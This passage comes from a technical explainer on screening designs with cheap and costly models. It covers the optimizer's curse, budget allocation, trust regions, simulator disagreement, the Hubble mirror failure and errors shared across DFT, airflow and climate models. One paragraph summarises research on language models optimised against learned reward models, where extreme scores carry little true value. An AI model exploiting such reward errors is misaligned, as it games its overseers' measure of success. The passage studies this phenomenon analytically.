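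One fresh run removes the average overstatement but not the uncertainty. If all of the check's error in the example is noise, a fresh V2 is right on average, but its standard deviation is 0.5, larger than the 0.43 overstatement it corrects. Hu and Tang tested the starting and final instructions on 64 new questions. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth as many as the search used, and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The remaining error was still as large as a typical gain, and they estimate that measuring a gain of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

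The rerun removes only the overstatement caused by noise. If noise makes up a fifth of the check's error variance in the example, the rerun removes about 0.09 of the 0.43 overstatement and leaves 0.34. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case for models fitted to data. The model is accurate on the data overall but wrong where data are sparse, and the option it rates highest has a real value of zero. Evaluating with separate data does not remove this overstatement.

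If each run of the check is noisy, the team also has to decide how to divide the runs among the promoted plans. *Optimal computing budget allocation* (OCBA) gives more runs to close rivals of the current leader and to plans with noisy scores. For two rivals *i* and *j* whose average scores are δ_i and δ_j behind the leader's, the numbers of runs should satisfy

N_i / N_j = ((σ_i/δ_i) / (σ_j/δ_j))²

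where σ_i and σ_j are the standard deviations of single runs. The leader gets σ_leader·√(Σ N_i²/σ_i²), summed over the rivals. Suppose the leader averages 80, one rival 78 and another 70, each with a standard deviation of 10. The closer rival then needs 25 times as many runs as the other. Out of 510 runs, about 250 go to the leader, 250 to the close rival and 10 to the third plan.

OCBA needs a few initial runs of every plan to estimate the gaps between their scores, and the team should update the allocation as new scores arrive. Because it maximizes the chance of picking the best plan, it assigns most runs to plans that are nearly tied, where a wrong choice loses little. Like a fresh run, it reduces only the noise in the scores.

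*Efficient Multi-Fidelity Simulation Optimization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) presents *ordinal transformation with optimal sampling*. This method ranks all the plans using the low-fidelity model, divides the ranking into groups of equal size, and runs a few plans from every group in the high-fidelity model. It then uses the OCBA formula to divide the remaining high-fidelity runs among the groups.

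Xu and colleagues tested their method on a simulated semiconductor factory with 37 machines in five work stations, which allows 780 different allocations of machines. The low-fidelity model, a set of standard queueing formulas, was far off on the average production time but ranked the allocations well. To find an allocation with a production time of 2,450, their method needed about 65 high-fidelity runs, compared with about 75 for OCBA on groups formed without the low-fidelity model. The saving is modest, and the experiment assumed that each high-fidelity result was free of noise. They also warn against running only the low-fidelity model's top group, because the model's bias is unknown in advance and the best plan may be ranked lower.

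### Heavy-tailed errors

So far we have assumed that very large errors are extremely rare, as they are under a bell curve. Some models produce them more often. For example, a physics simulator may let two solid parts overlap and then push them apart with enormous force, and a policy that triggers this could score far above anything a real robot can achieve. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential.

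Suppose the true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, but the chance that V1 overstates a plan by more than x is 1/x² for large x. As the number of plans grows from 1,000 to a million, the median of the largest error rises from about 38 to about 1,200, while the average of the best true value rises only from 3.2 to 4.9. The plan with the top score therefore almost certainly has a huge error. If the errors are independent of true value, that plan is on average hardly better than a random one.

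Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved this in general. They studied language models trained to maximize a learned reward, but the theorem covers any score that is the sum of a true value and an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true values, then as the threshold *t* rises,

average of μ among plans with V1 ≥ t → average of μ among all plans

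A very high score can carry almost no information about a candidate's true value. But if the error's tail falls off fast enough and true values have no upper limit, the average true value of candidates scoring above a threshold provably grows without limit as the threshold rises.

Both theorems assume that the error is independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that this holds in practice. In their example, only mediocre plans, with true values between −1 and 1, have errors, which follow a wide bell curve centered on zero. The very highest scores still belong almost entirely to mediocre plans, because good plans have no errors to raise their scores. A simulator that is accurate for careful gaits and erratic for strange ones could have this pattern.

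Later work examined what happens without independence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, had distinguished between extreme optimization that is useless for the true goal and optimization that harms it, and proved that the outcome depends on the tail of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, then allowed the error to depend on true value. If both follow bell curves, the average true value of plans scoring above a high threshold *t* is about

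t · (Var(μ) + Cov) / (Var(μ) + Var(e) + 2·Cov)

where Cov is the covariance between true value and error. With no covariance and equal variances, this is half of *t*, the same factor as in the shrinkage example. True value keeps rising with the score as long as true values vary more than errors. If errors vary more and worse plans have larger errors, the factor can be negative. For variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, it is −0.25, so the plans with the highest scores are worse than average. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors go with the lowest true values. There, raising the threshold drives true value down to its minimum.

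There is little evidence on how common heavy tails are. Kwa and colleagues examined two learned reward models for language models. Most of the samples looked light-tailed and one was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards and found only small gains. They did not test physics simulators and could not search every possible text.

Promoting more plans can help much more when the low-fidelity model's errors have heavy tails. In the extreme case, the promoted plans are no better than random ones, so only the check can identify the good ones. With the check from the earlier example, whose errors follow a bell curve, the winner then has an average true value of 1.38 if ten plans are promoted and 2.24 if 100 are. The extra 90 runs add nearly 0.9, compared with at most about 0.1 before. A larger search in the low-fidelity model may even do harm, and in drug screening, larger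 libraries also contain more molecules that the scoring program wrongly rates highly.

The usual shrinkage formula also fails here, because its estimate always rises with the score. With heavy-tailed errors, the correct estimate eventually falls back toward the average as scores rise, since an absurdly high score is almost certainly wrong. A team can cap V1 at the best physically plausible value, so that no single error dominates the ranking, and use some of its check runs on lower-ranked plans. It can also look at the winner's lead. When 1,000 scores follow a bell curve, the top two are on average only about 0.3 standard deviations apart. If one plan leads by several standard deviations, the team should find out why it scores so high before using check runs on it.

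## Reading disagreement between the models

After the check, the team has two scores for each promoted plan, and the scores rarely match. The difference may be noise, an offset that affects all plans alike, or a sign that the plan exploits an error in the lower-fidelity model. To tell these apart, the team needs to know how much the two scores usually differ.

### How large a gap is unusual

The gap for a plan is D = V1 − V2. The team first measures it on ordinary plans, which nobody has optimized in the cheap model, and then computes

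standardized gap = (D − average gap of ordinary plans) / standard deviation of their gaps

Suppose 30 ordinary walking policies score on average 8 points higher in the low-fidelity model than in the high-fidelity one, and these gaps have a standard deviation of 5 points. An optimized policy scores 92 in the low-fidelity model and 66 in the high-fidelity one, a gap of 26 points. Its standardized gap is (26 − 8)/5 = 3.6. If the gaps follow a bell curve, only about one ordinary policy in 6,000 would have a gap this large, so the optimized policy probably exploits errors in the low-fidelity model. The usual offset of 8 points is harmless, and the team can subtract it.

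The optimizer's curse accounts for part of an optimized plan's gap. In the earlier example with 1,000 plans, the top plan's V1 is on average 2.29 above its true value, so its average gap is also 2.29. Over all 1,000 plans the gaps have a standard deviation of 1.12, so the top plan typically has a standardized gap of 2.0 even if the lower-fidelity model's error on this plan is no larger than expected from selection.

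The straight line that predicts V2 from V1 allows for this:

adjusted gap = (V2 predicted from V1 − actual V2) / spread of V2 around the line

In the example, the predicted V2 is half of V1, and the spread is 0.87. A plan with a V1 of 4.6 and a V2 of 2.3 has an adjusted gap of zero. It is as overrated as top plans usually are, and shrinkage corrects its score. If its V2 were −0.3 instead, the adjusted gap would be 3, which suggests an error that did not show up on ordinary plans. The line is less reliable for top plans because few ordinary plans score as high. With 50 ordinary plans, the uncertainty in the slope alone makes the prediction for a V1 of 4.6 uncertain by about 0.4.

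Both formulas need a good estimate of the usual spread. With ten plans, the estimated standard deviation is uncertain by about 24%, and with 30 by about 13%. The team should also run as many episodes for each ordinary plan as for the optimized one, because fewer episodes mean more noise, which widens the gaps. A small gap is weaker evidence than a large one, because two models that share the same error will agree.

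### Trust regions

A search can also use the gap while it is still running. Alexandrov, Dennis and colleagues, in *A Trust Region Framework for Managing the Use of Approximation Models*, let the search use the cheap model only within a certain distance of the current plan, called the *trust region*. The search repeats these steps:

1. The program corrects the cheap model so that its score and slope match the check's at the current plan.
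2. It looks for the best plan in the corrected model within the trust region.
3. It runs that plan in the check and computes *r*, the gain under the check divided by the gain that the cheap model predicted.
4. It moves to the new plan if the check score has improved at all, and otherwise stays where it is.
5. If *r* is below a lower limit, typically 0.10, it makes the region smaller than the step it has just tried. If *r* is above an upper limit, typically 0.75, it widens the region. In between, it sets the radius to the length of the step.

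Suppose the lower-fidelity model predicts a gain of 4 points for a step of length 0.2, which reaches the edge of the region. In this example, the program shrinks the region by halving the step length and widens it by doubling the radius.

| Gain under the check | Ratio r | New plan | Next radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 0.90 | accept | 0.4 |
| 1 | 0.25 | accept | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | accept | 0.1 |
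| −2 | −0.50 | reject | 0.1 |

In the second row, the plan delivers a quarter of the promised gain. The program keeps the plan because it is still better than the old one, but does not widen the search region for the next step. A ratio above 1 also widens the region, even though the lower-fidelity model underestimated the gain, because the search uses that model only to find improvements. Alexandrov and colleagues add that a low ratio can be a reason to switch to a more accurate approximation, and a high ratio a reason to try one that needs less computation.

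A constant offset between the models does not affect *r*, because the numerator and denominator are both differences, and the correction in step 1 removes the offset anyway. If the low-fidelity model gives the current plan 80 points and the higher-fidelity simulator gives it 60, the program can multiply the low-fidelity scores by 0.75 and let that factor vary linearly with the design variables so that the slopes match too. Matching the slopes requires the slope of the higher-fidelity score, which many simulators do not supply. March and Willcox, in *Provably Convergent Multifidelity Optimization Algorithm Not Requiring High-Fidelity Derivatives*, avoid this requirement by fitting a smooth function to the differences between the two models' scores at several nearby plans and adding that function to the low-fidelity model.

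The convergence proof holds for any starting plan. It assumes that the higher-fidelity simulator's score is smooth and bounded, that the lower-fidelity model's curvature is bounded, and that each step's predicted gain is at least a fixed fraction of the gain a linear approximation would predict. Under these assumptions, the slope of the higher-fidelity score comes arbitrarily close to zero as the search continues. The search therefore approaches a plan that small changes can hardly improve, usually a local optimum. A much better plan may exist elsewhere, and the proof sets no limit on how many higher-fidelity runs the search takes.

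As with multi-fidelity Bayesian optimization, the guarantee covers only V2, and the final plan still needs a separate test. In slides on their method, March and Willcox (2010) define the high-fidelity model as the best one "available and affordable". They mention an airflow computation that took 29,201 processor-hours, more than three years on a single processor, so this definition can exclude many models that take too long to run.

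Noise makes the ratio hard to interpret. If each check score has a standard error of 1 point, the standard error is about 1.4 points for the gain and about 0.35 for a ratio of 0.25. The true ratio could then lie in any of the three ranges. Running both plans with the same random seeds usually reduces this noise. *Adaptive Sampling-Based Bi-Fidelity Stochastic Trust Region Method for Derivative-Free Stochastic Optimization* (2024) describes a trust-region method for noisy simulators that decides during the search how many runs each estimate needs. It uses the lower-fidelity model to pick new plans only when the two models appear highly correlated.

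### Learning where a simulator fails

A trust region keeps the search close to plans that the team has already checked. The *transferability approach*, which Koos, Mouret and Doncieux developed for robots, lets the search go anywhere but favors plans on which simulation and reality are likely to agree. *Crossing the Reality Gap* (2013) describes this as making the search aware of the simulator's limits.

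*Evolving a Behavioral Repertoire for a Walking Robot* (2013) explains the procedure. During the search, the team runs a few of the candidate controllers on the physical robot and measures how far its behaviour differs from the simulation. A statistical model learns to predict this difference for controllers not tried on the robot. The search then looks for controllers that perform well in the simulator and have a small predicted difference.

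With a controller optimized only in simulation, a four-legged robot walked 1.29 metres in ten seconds in simulation but 0.41 metres in reality. The transferability approach found a controller with which the robot walked less far in simulation (1.19 metres) but much farther in reality (1.09 metres).

This works because the simulator is compared with the real robot. If a team replaced the robot with a second simulator, the same procedure would favour controllers that both simulators score alike, including those that both overrate. Even with a real robot, the search tends to avoid any movement that the simulator gets wrong, and some of those movements may be good. *Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* (2020), a review, concludes that the accuracy of the modelling tool still limits the design process. The prediction also rests on only a few trials,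 so a controller unlike those tested may look transferable when it isn't.

### The same driving tests in two simulators

Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, measured how often two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, disagree. They tested PeVi, a system that warns drivers of pedestrians, on a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, starting point and direction to find dangerous situations. It produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all collisions or near misses. They called a scenario unsafe if PeVi also failed to detect the pedestrian, which happened in 229 scenarios in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC.

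From these totals, the simulators look interchangeable. Borg and colleagues then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other one.

| Found in | Rerun in | Unsafe, stayed unsafe | Safe, stayed safe | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | Pro-SiVIC | 78 of 229 (34%) | 133 of 171 (78%) | 189 of 400 (47%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | PreScan | 212 of 236 (90%) | 164 of 164 (100%) | 24 of 400 (6%) |

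Two-thirds of the failures found in PreScan disappeared in Pro-SiVIC. In 106 of those 151 scenarios, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. The study included no tests with a real car, so the missing failures could be false ones produced by PreScan or real ones that Pro-SiVIC does not reproduce. In both simulators, though, PeVi missed the pedestrian in every scenario in which the car went faster than 72 km/h.

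The study also shows that a standardized gap can mislead. One of the three measures guiding the search was the shortest time to collision, which PeVi's software recorded as 4 seconds when the sensor did not detect the pedestrian or the pedestrian stayed far away. When the PreScan scenarios ran in Pro-SiVIC, this measure changed by at most half a second in 214 cases and by at least 3.5 seconds in 118. With gaps like these, the standard deviation is roughly 1.5 seconds, and even a gap of 4 seconds is less than two standard deviations from the average. A team should therefore plot the gaps before computing anything. Here, counting how often the sensor detects the pedestrian in only one of the simulators would be more useful. The distance between the pedestrian and the warning area in front of the car, which does not depend on the simulated sensor, was the most consistent measure. Borg and colleagues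 recommend choosing measures of this kind.

Biagiola, Stocco and colleagues (2023), in *Two is Better Than One*, asked whether two simulators together predict failures better than either alone. They tested three neural networks that steer a car along a lane, each in two versions, one trained on plain simulator images and the other on images altered to look real. The simulators were BeamNG, which models the car as a deformable body, and Udacity, which models it as a rigid one. For each type of road, the researchers multiplied the failure rates from the two simulators, so the combined rate was high only if the car often left its lane in both.

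The researchers compared the predictions with results from a third simulator, a detailed model of a small electric car. The table gives a score that combines the share of predicted failures that occurred with the share of actual failures that were predicted. A perfect predictor scores 1, and guessing would score about the share of road types with failures, which is 0.1 to 0.2 on average.

| Network and images | BeamNG | Udacity | Both |
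|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, plain | 0.654 | 0.512 | 0.684 |
| Dave-2, realistic | 0.403 | 0.306 | 0.398 |
| Chauffeur, plain | 0.774 | 0.715 | 0.742 |
| Chauffeur, realistic | 0.481 | 0.300 | 0.496 |
| Epoch, plain | 0.599 | 0.604 | 0.622 |
| Epoch, realistic | 0.586 | 0.565 | 0.641 |

The combination was best in four of the six cases, but its average of 0.60 is barely above BeamNG's 0.58. It is well above Udacity's 0.50, so the main benefit is protection against picking the worse simulator, which a team can't identify without real results. The "real" results in this comparison came from another simulator. Earlier work had found that three such networks steered similarly in that simulator and on the physical car, which supports the comparison but doesn't prove that the failures match.

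Biagiola and colleagues count a failure only when both simulators show one, because tests on real roads are scarce and they want to reserve them for likely failures. A team using two simulators to screen plans should instead stop any plan that fails in either. Suppose each simulator catches 80% of bad plans and wrongly fails 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent. Stopping only plans that fail in both catches 64% of bad plans and stops 1% of good ones. Stopping plans that fail in either catches 96% of bad plans but stops 19% of good ones.

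### The Hubble mirror

In the driving studies, there was no special reason to trust one simulator over the other. The builders of the Hubble Space Telescope trusted one instrument more than the others, but that instrument was wrong. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) explains how this happened.

The telescope's main mirror is 2.4 metres across. The contractor, Perkin-Elmer, shaped it by repeatedly measuring the surface and polishing away the errors. The measuring instrument, a reflective null corrector, used two small mirrors and a lens to produce an optical template of the correct shape. Its parts had to be positioned to within 10 micrometres, but the lens was off by 1.3 millimetres. A technician had probably measured from the cap on a measuring rod instead of from the end of the rod, because some of the cap's non-reflecting coating had broken off.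 The polishers then matched the mirror to the wrong template almost perfectly. The finished surface was too flat towards the edge, which caused an error of 0.4 wavelengths of light, ten times the tolerance.

Perkin-Elmer also used this instrument for the final test, so it served as both the cheap model and the check. The mirror passed. Two other instruments, intended for other purposes, had shown the error:

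- The inverse null corrector imitated the reflection from a perfect mirror and helped to align the equipment. It showed a distortion every time, and the staff blamed the instrument's own lenses.
- The refractive null corrector, built only from lenses, measured the curvature at the mirror's centre. It too showed a distortion, which the staff dismissed because they considered the instrument less precise.

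The two cruder instruments were accurate enough to detect the mirror's error of 0.4 wavelengths, although Perkin-Elmer had concluded that only the reflective null corrector could measure the mirror to an accuracy of 0.01 wavelengths. The investigators later found that the refractive instrument was accurate to better than 0.02 wavelengths and the inverse one to better than 0.14. The error was about 20 times the first instrument's uncertainty and three times the second's, but nobody had calculated these ratios when the results came in. The staff compared the instruments with each other and believed the more precise one. They should have compared the size of the disagreement with the accuracy of the cruder instruments.

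A disagreement does not show which model is wrong. The model that takes more compute or is more precise is often more likely to be right, but it can still be set up incorrectly, just as a precise optical instrument can have a lens in the wrong place. For example, a wrong unit or a mistyped mass in the higher-fidelity simulator can make a good plan look as if it exploits a flaw in the original simulator.

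### False alarms and who should investigate

Many large gaps are harmless. If a team promotes 20 ordinary plans and the gaps follow a bell curve, the chance that at least one is more than two standard deviations above average is 37%. For three standard deviations, it is under 3%. A team can sensibly rerun a plan in both models when its adjusted gap exceeds 2, and hold the plan back until someone has explained the gap if it still exceeds 3. People stop taking alarms seriously when they get too many. At Perkin-Elmer, the alignment test showed the same distortion each time, and staff may have come to see it as normal.

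The models may disagree for reasons that have nothing to do with the plan. In Borg and colleagues' Pro-SiVIC setup, PeVi missed about a fifth of the simulator's messages because its software was too slow to receive them all. They ran each scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result to keep the losses from affecting the comparison. An investigation of a disagreement should therefore start by confirming that both models received the same plan, starting state and units.

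The next step is to run both models from the same state and find the moment when they diverge. If a simulated robot's foot slides in one simulator and grips in the other, somebody can drag the foot across a real floor with a spring scale and measure the friction. This shows which simulator is closer to the real friction and costs much less than a walking trial. Adjusting the higher-fidelity simulator until it agrees with the simpler one would remove the disagreement without explaining it. If the team corrects either model, it has to measure the gap between them on ordinary plans again, because that gap will have changed.

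The people who found the plan want it to pass, and those who run the check may be reluctant to doubt their own simulator, so neither group should decide alone whether a disagreement between the models matters. At Perkin-Elmer, some members of the division that made the mirror were deeply concerned about the conflicting results, but their concerns went no further than the division's managers. The scientists who had designed the instruments never saw the data. The quality inspectors were not optical experts, and they reported to the manager of the project they were inspecting. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), the chairman of the investigation said that senior staff had blamed the results on faulty test equipment.

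NASA concluded that projects should not dismiss such concerns without a review that includes NASA's own managers, and that quality inspectors need a separate reporting line to top management. The reviewer also needs enough expertise to question the explanation given for a disagreement. Perkin-Elmer's staff explained theirs by saying that the lenses in the inverse null corrector were wrongly spaced. An independent measurement of that instrument could have tested this explanation before the telescope was launched.

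## When the costlier model shares the error

Two simulators can agree because they share an error. The two cruder instruments at Perkin-Elmer could reveal the error in the Hubble mirror because neither had the third instrument's misplaced lens. If all three had shared that fault, their measurements would have matched, and nobody would have had a reason to look further.

### Splitting the error

Each score is the true value plus two kinds of error:

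V1 = μ + c + e1

V2 = μ + c + e2

Here *c* is the *shared error*, which the plan gets in both models. The *private errors* e1 and e2 each occur in one model only. Subtracting the second line from the first gives

V1 − V2 = e1 − e2

Subtracting one model's prediction from the other's cancels the shared error along with the true value, so neither the standardized nor the adjusted gap reveals it.

Suppose the true values and the errors are independent and follow bell curves with mean zero. The variance is 1 for μ, 0.25 for c and 0.75 for e1, which gives V1 a variance of 2. If the search picks a plan with a V1 of 4, each part contributes on average in proportion to its variance:

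- true value: 4 · 1/2 = 2
- shared error: 4 · 0.25/2 = 0.5
- private error of the cheap model: 4 · 0.75/2 = 1.5

The search did not use e2, so e2 still averages zero, and the expected check score is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The lower-fidelity model overstated the plan's score by 2 points. The check removes 1.5 points of that error but does not detect the remaining 0.5.

Even if more runs of the check removed e2 completely, the team would learn only the sum μ + c. When that sum is 2.5, the best estimate of μ is 2, with a standard deviation of 0.45 that further runs cannot reduce.

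The next table keeps V1's total error the same and varies how much of it is shared. The plan again has a V1 of 4, and the check is assumed to have no private error.

| Variance of c | True value | Check score | Overstatement left | Correlation of V1 and V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 |

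The more error two simulators share, the better their scores correlate and the less useful the higher-fidelity one is as a check. A team that chooses a higher-fidelity simulator because its scores correlate well with those of the lower-fidelity simulator may be choosing the one that shares the most error with it.

Shared error also distorts the shrinkage factor that a team estimates from the slope of the line predicting V2 from V1. Here the slope is 1.25/2 = 0.625, but the correct factor is 0.5. The slope is too high because the line predicts the check score V2, which includes the shared error c.

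A search can exploit the shared error c only because c varies between plans. If c is negative for a good plan, both models underrate the plan and the team never tries it.

### How models come to share an error

Several clear cases come from the search for new crystals. Chemists calculate a crystal's energy with *density functional theory* (DFT), an approximate form of quantum mechanics, and predict that it is stable if no mixture of competing compounds has a lower energy. The A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, chose its targets from such predictions and tried to make them from powders, as Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*.

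Models often share an error because they solve the same equations. Density functional theory (DFT) predicts that LaMnO₃, an oxide that chemists have often made, is unstable by 120 millielectronvolts per atom. This makes La₅Mn₅O₁₆, a compound of the same elements, look stable by comparison. Every time the A-Lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, it got LaMnO₃. A finer DFT calculation with the same approximations would probably have supported the wrong prediction.

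Two models can also share an error because they use the same input data, even if their equations are right. Szymanski and colleagues traced a problem with another target, YbMoO₄, to a *pseudopotential*, a simplified description of an atom's inner electrons that the calculation takes as an input. The pseudopotential used in the Materials Project, a large public database, made the common oxide Yb₂O₃ look less stable than it is, which made YbMoO₄ look stable. Any other program that used this pseudopotential would have the same error.

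Sometimes a team trains the faster model on outputs from the same simulator that checks its candidates. GNoME, a Google DeepMind project, trained neural networks on DFT energies, used them to select candidate crystals, and evaluated the selected crystals with DFT. The networks learn DFT's systematic errors too, so they share nearly all of the check's error. The DFT check can therefore reveal where the networks failed to reproduce DFT, but not where DFT itself is wrong.

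Modelers can easily carry idealized conditions from one model to the next because they save work. At the High-Lift Prediction Workshops, teams compute the airflow around the same wing, with slats and flaps extended as for landing, and compare the results with wind-tunnel tests. *High-Lift Prediction Workshops* (Rumsey, 2024) reports that in 2010 most teams left out the brackets that hold the slats. In 2013, most computations without brackets predicted that lift would keep rising well beyond the angle at which the wing stalled in the tunnel. The brackets disturb the air behind them, and comparing computations that all left them out could not have shown this effect.

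Finally, both models may be used to answer the wrong question. The A-Lab's targets were supposed to be new, which in practice meant that the Materials Project marked them as "theoretical" because a database of known crystals did not include them. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, object that this database lacks many known compounds. A more accurate energy calculation would not have shown which targets were already known. Programmers who work separately from the same faulty requirements face the same problem.

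### Crystals predicted with perfect order

DFT databases also idealize crystals by assigning one particular element to each position, which has affected many more predictions than any single bad input. In real crystals, two similar elements often share a set of positions at random, which chemists call *disorder*. According to *Agentic Global Optimization of Site-Disordered Crystalline Materials* (2026), nearly half of the experimentally verified structures in the main database of inorganic crystals have some disorder. Standard calculations can't place half an atom of each element on a site, so the databases list ordered versions. Such a version may be a known disordered material under a different description, and may never form with the predicted order.

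The A-Lab's developers first reported making 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues reexamined the X-ray data and concluded that none were new. They found that about two thirds were probably known disordered versions of the predicted crystals, and that the three they considered correctly made had already been reported.

The developers, Szymanski and colleagues, replied in an *Author Correction* (2026). It concedes the main point on novelty, saying that the materials were new to the prediction platform but not necessarily new to science. The developers also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, outside reviewers assessed that work, and the count of successes is now 36 of 57. The correction states that partly disordered versions count as successes. Under that definition, the laboratory may well have made most of what it aimed for, but the results can't be used to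 test whether the predicted order was right.

The physical experiment did not settle whether the compounds were ordered or disordered, because the A-Lab used the predictions to interpret it. A measurement is an independent check on a model only if it could have contradicted the assumption in question. The A-Lab had no measured X-ray patterns for its targets, so it simulated them from the computed crystals. For Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, the ordered and disordered versions have almost identical patterns, so a good match supports both. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the patterns differ by a peak at 9.3 degrees, but the A-Lab's data start at 10 degrees.

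Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues used a stricter definition of success in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (2026). They melted together the elements of 34 compounds that at least one of three DFT databases lists as stable or nearly stable, and compared ordered and disordered models of the resulting materials.

| Outcome | Compounds |
|---|---|
| A predicted stable structure formed | 6 |
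| A different ordered structure formed | 2 |
| The predicted structure formed without its full order | 10 |
| Another disordered alloy formed | 1 |
| The elements separated into other compounds | 11 |
| Unresolved | 4 |

Of the six in the first row, two were already known and a third was nearly, but not fully, ordered. Agreement between databases did not prevent errors: all three list Sc₂Pd₅Au as stable, by 10, 13 and 35 meV per atom, but in the sample palladium and gold were randomly mixed over the same positions. The databases are separate projects, but all use DFT on perfectly ordered crystals.

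Disorder accounts for only about a third of the 34 outcomes, so the assumption of perfect order was not the only problem. Some of the separated compounds might have formed with another method of synthesis. Shared assumptions also do little harm where they hold. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe earlier work by Gautier and colleagues, who predicted compounds within a single, well-understood chemical family and made 15 of 16 in the predicted ordered structure.

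### Airflow programs that agree with each other

Most of the programs at the high-lift workshops use the *Reynolds-averaged Navier–Stokes* (RANS) equations. These describe the average flow, and a separate formula, the turbulence model, accounts for the effect of turbulent eddies. The most popular turbulence model is Spalart–Allmaras. Programs that share it should give the same answer for the same wing, but for years their answers differed, particularly near maximum lift.

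Much of the disagreement came from errors specific to individual submissions. In 2017 the organizers gave participants a simple test of the Spalart–Allmaras model, and only 6 of 19 programs agreed almost perfectly with the two reference programs. By 2022 nearly all the submissions to a similar test were acceptable, but the results for the full wing still differed widely, probably because the meshes were too coarse. Spalart–Allmaras results from teams whose software automatically refined the mesh where needed were typically very close to each other.

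Near maximum lift, RANS computations usually show a large area of *separation* on the outer wing, where the air no longer follows the surface. In the wind tunnel, oil spread on the wing to make the flow visible shows much less of it. Rumsey concludes that RANS is unreliable in this regime. Better meshes had reduced the errors specific to each program, which brought the programs' results closer together but not reliably closer to the experiment. The software company Flexcompute reports in *Lecture 3* that at high angles, a finer mesh made its own computations agree less well with the experiment. Presumably the coarse mesh had been hiding part of the error in the equations.

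Agreement with a measured total can also mislead. In the few cases where RANS predicted the maximum lift reasonably well, it usually had too much separation on the outer wing and too little near the fuselage. The two errors partly cancelled, leaving only a small error in the tested wing's total lift. But a design search that changed only the outer wing could upset that balance, and every program with the same turbulence model would mispredict the new design's lift in a similar way. It's therefore worth comparing the flow pattern with experiment as well as the total lift.

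These programs agree well in easier conditions. For a plain wing and fuselage below stall, all the lift coefficients in the AIAA High Lift Prediction Workshop's *HLPW5 Overall Summary* (2024) lay between 1.065 and 1.085, including those from programs that had not passed the test of the formula. Even in this case, the programs computed different effects of turbulence near separated flow.

### How many climate models there really are

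Dozens of research centres simulate the Earth's climate and often average the results, so climate scientists have tested whether many models together make up for the faults of each one. The average is better than a single model to the extent that the models' errors differ.

If the errors of *n* models all have the same variance and every pair has a correlation of *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of

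n / (1 + (n − 1)·r)

models with independent errors. In the earlier example, a quarter of V1's error variance is shared. If other models had the same split, r would be 0.25, and 24 of them would be worth only 3.6 independent ones. A thousand would be worth just under 4, because averaging removes the private errors and leaves c.

Pennell and Reichler (2010), in *On the Number of Effective Climate Models*, estimated the effective number of independent models among 24 climate models by comparing their simulations of twentieth-century climate. Two different methods both gave a number much smaller than 24, and each added model contributed less new information than the one before. This was partly because some models came from the same centre, but there were similarities across all the models. They warn that the usual ways of combining climate models may lead to overconfident predictions.

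The models' history explains some of this. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy*, found that most models of a new generation were strongly tied to their predecessors, and that some shared ideas and code. Kuma and colleagues (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, found that this dependence grew stronger in the following generation, partly because the same model contributed more runs.

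Common ancestry is not always a bad sign. Knutti and colleagues also found that the new generation of models agreed better with observations than the old one and no longer included the poorest models. Good code gets reused, and two models may agree because both are right. Common ancestry is therefore a place where a shared error could come from, and only observations can show whether there is one. Similar errors for the twentieth century are also imperfect evidence about a warmer climate, which nobody has observed yet.

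### Estimating the shared error before a trial

The two scores alone are not enough to determine how large c is. Their covariance over many plans equals the variance of μ plus the variance of c, and separating the two terms requires outside information. There are three ways to get it.

The most direct way to estimate c is to compare the check with real outcomes of earlier plans. For each plan, V2 minus the real result equals c + e2, apart from noise in the trial. If the team chose the plans by V1 alone, e2 averages zero and the average difference estimates the average c for such plans. In the example, where the expected c is 0.5, ten plans with a V1 of 4 would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.15 if the check and the trials were free of noise. If the team tried only plans that had passed the check, the average difference overestimates c, because plans with a high e2 were more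 likely to pass. Using fresh runs of the check in the comparison removes the part of this bias that comes from noise in the check.

A statistical model based on thousands of past outcomes can predict where the shared error is likely. Di Gianluca and colleagues looked up the results of a model that estimates the probability of disorder from a compound's formula alone. It gives a probability above 50% for nine of the ten compounds that formed without their full order, which would have been a useful warning. But it doesn't detect the other known errors. It gives a probability of 20% or less for nine of the eleven compounds that separated into other compounds.

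Past outcomes also apply only to plans of the same kind. Gautier's group succeeded with 15 of 16 compounds. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite another group, working with sulfides and selenides, that tried 15 and made none. An estimate of c based on the first group's records would have been badly wrong for the second group's compounds.

A second approach is to build a model on different assumptions. If its score is V3 = μ + e3, with no share in c, then

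V2 − V3 = c + e2 − e3

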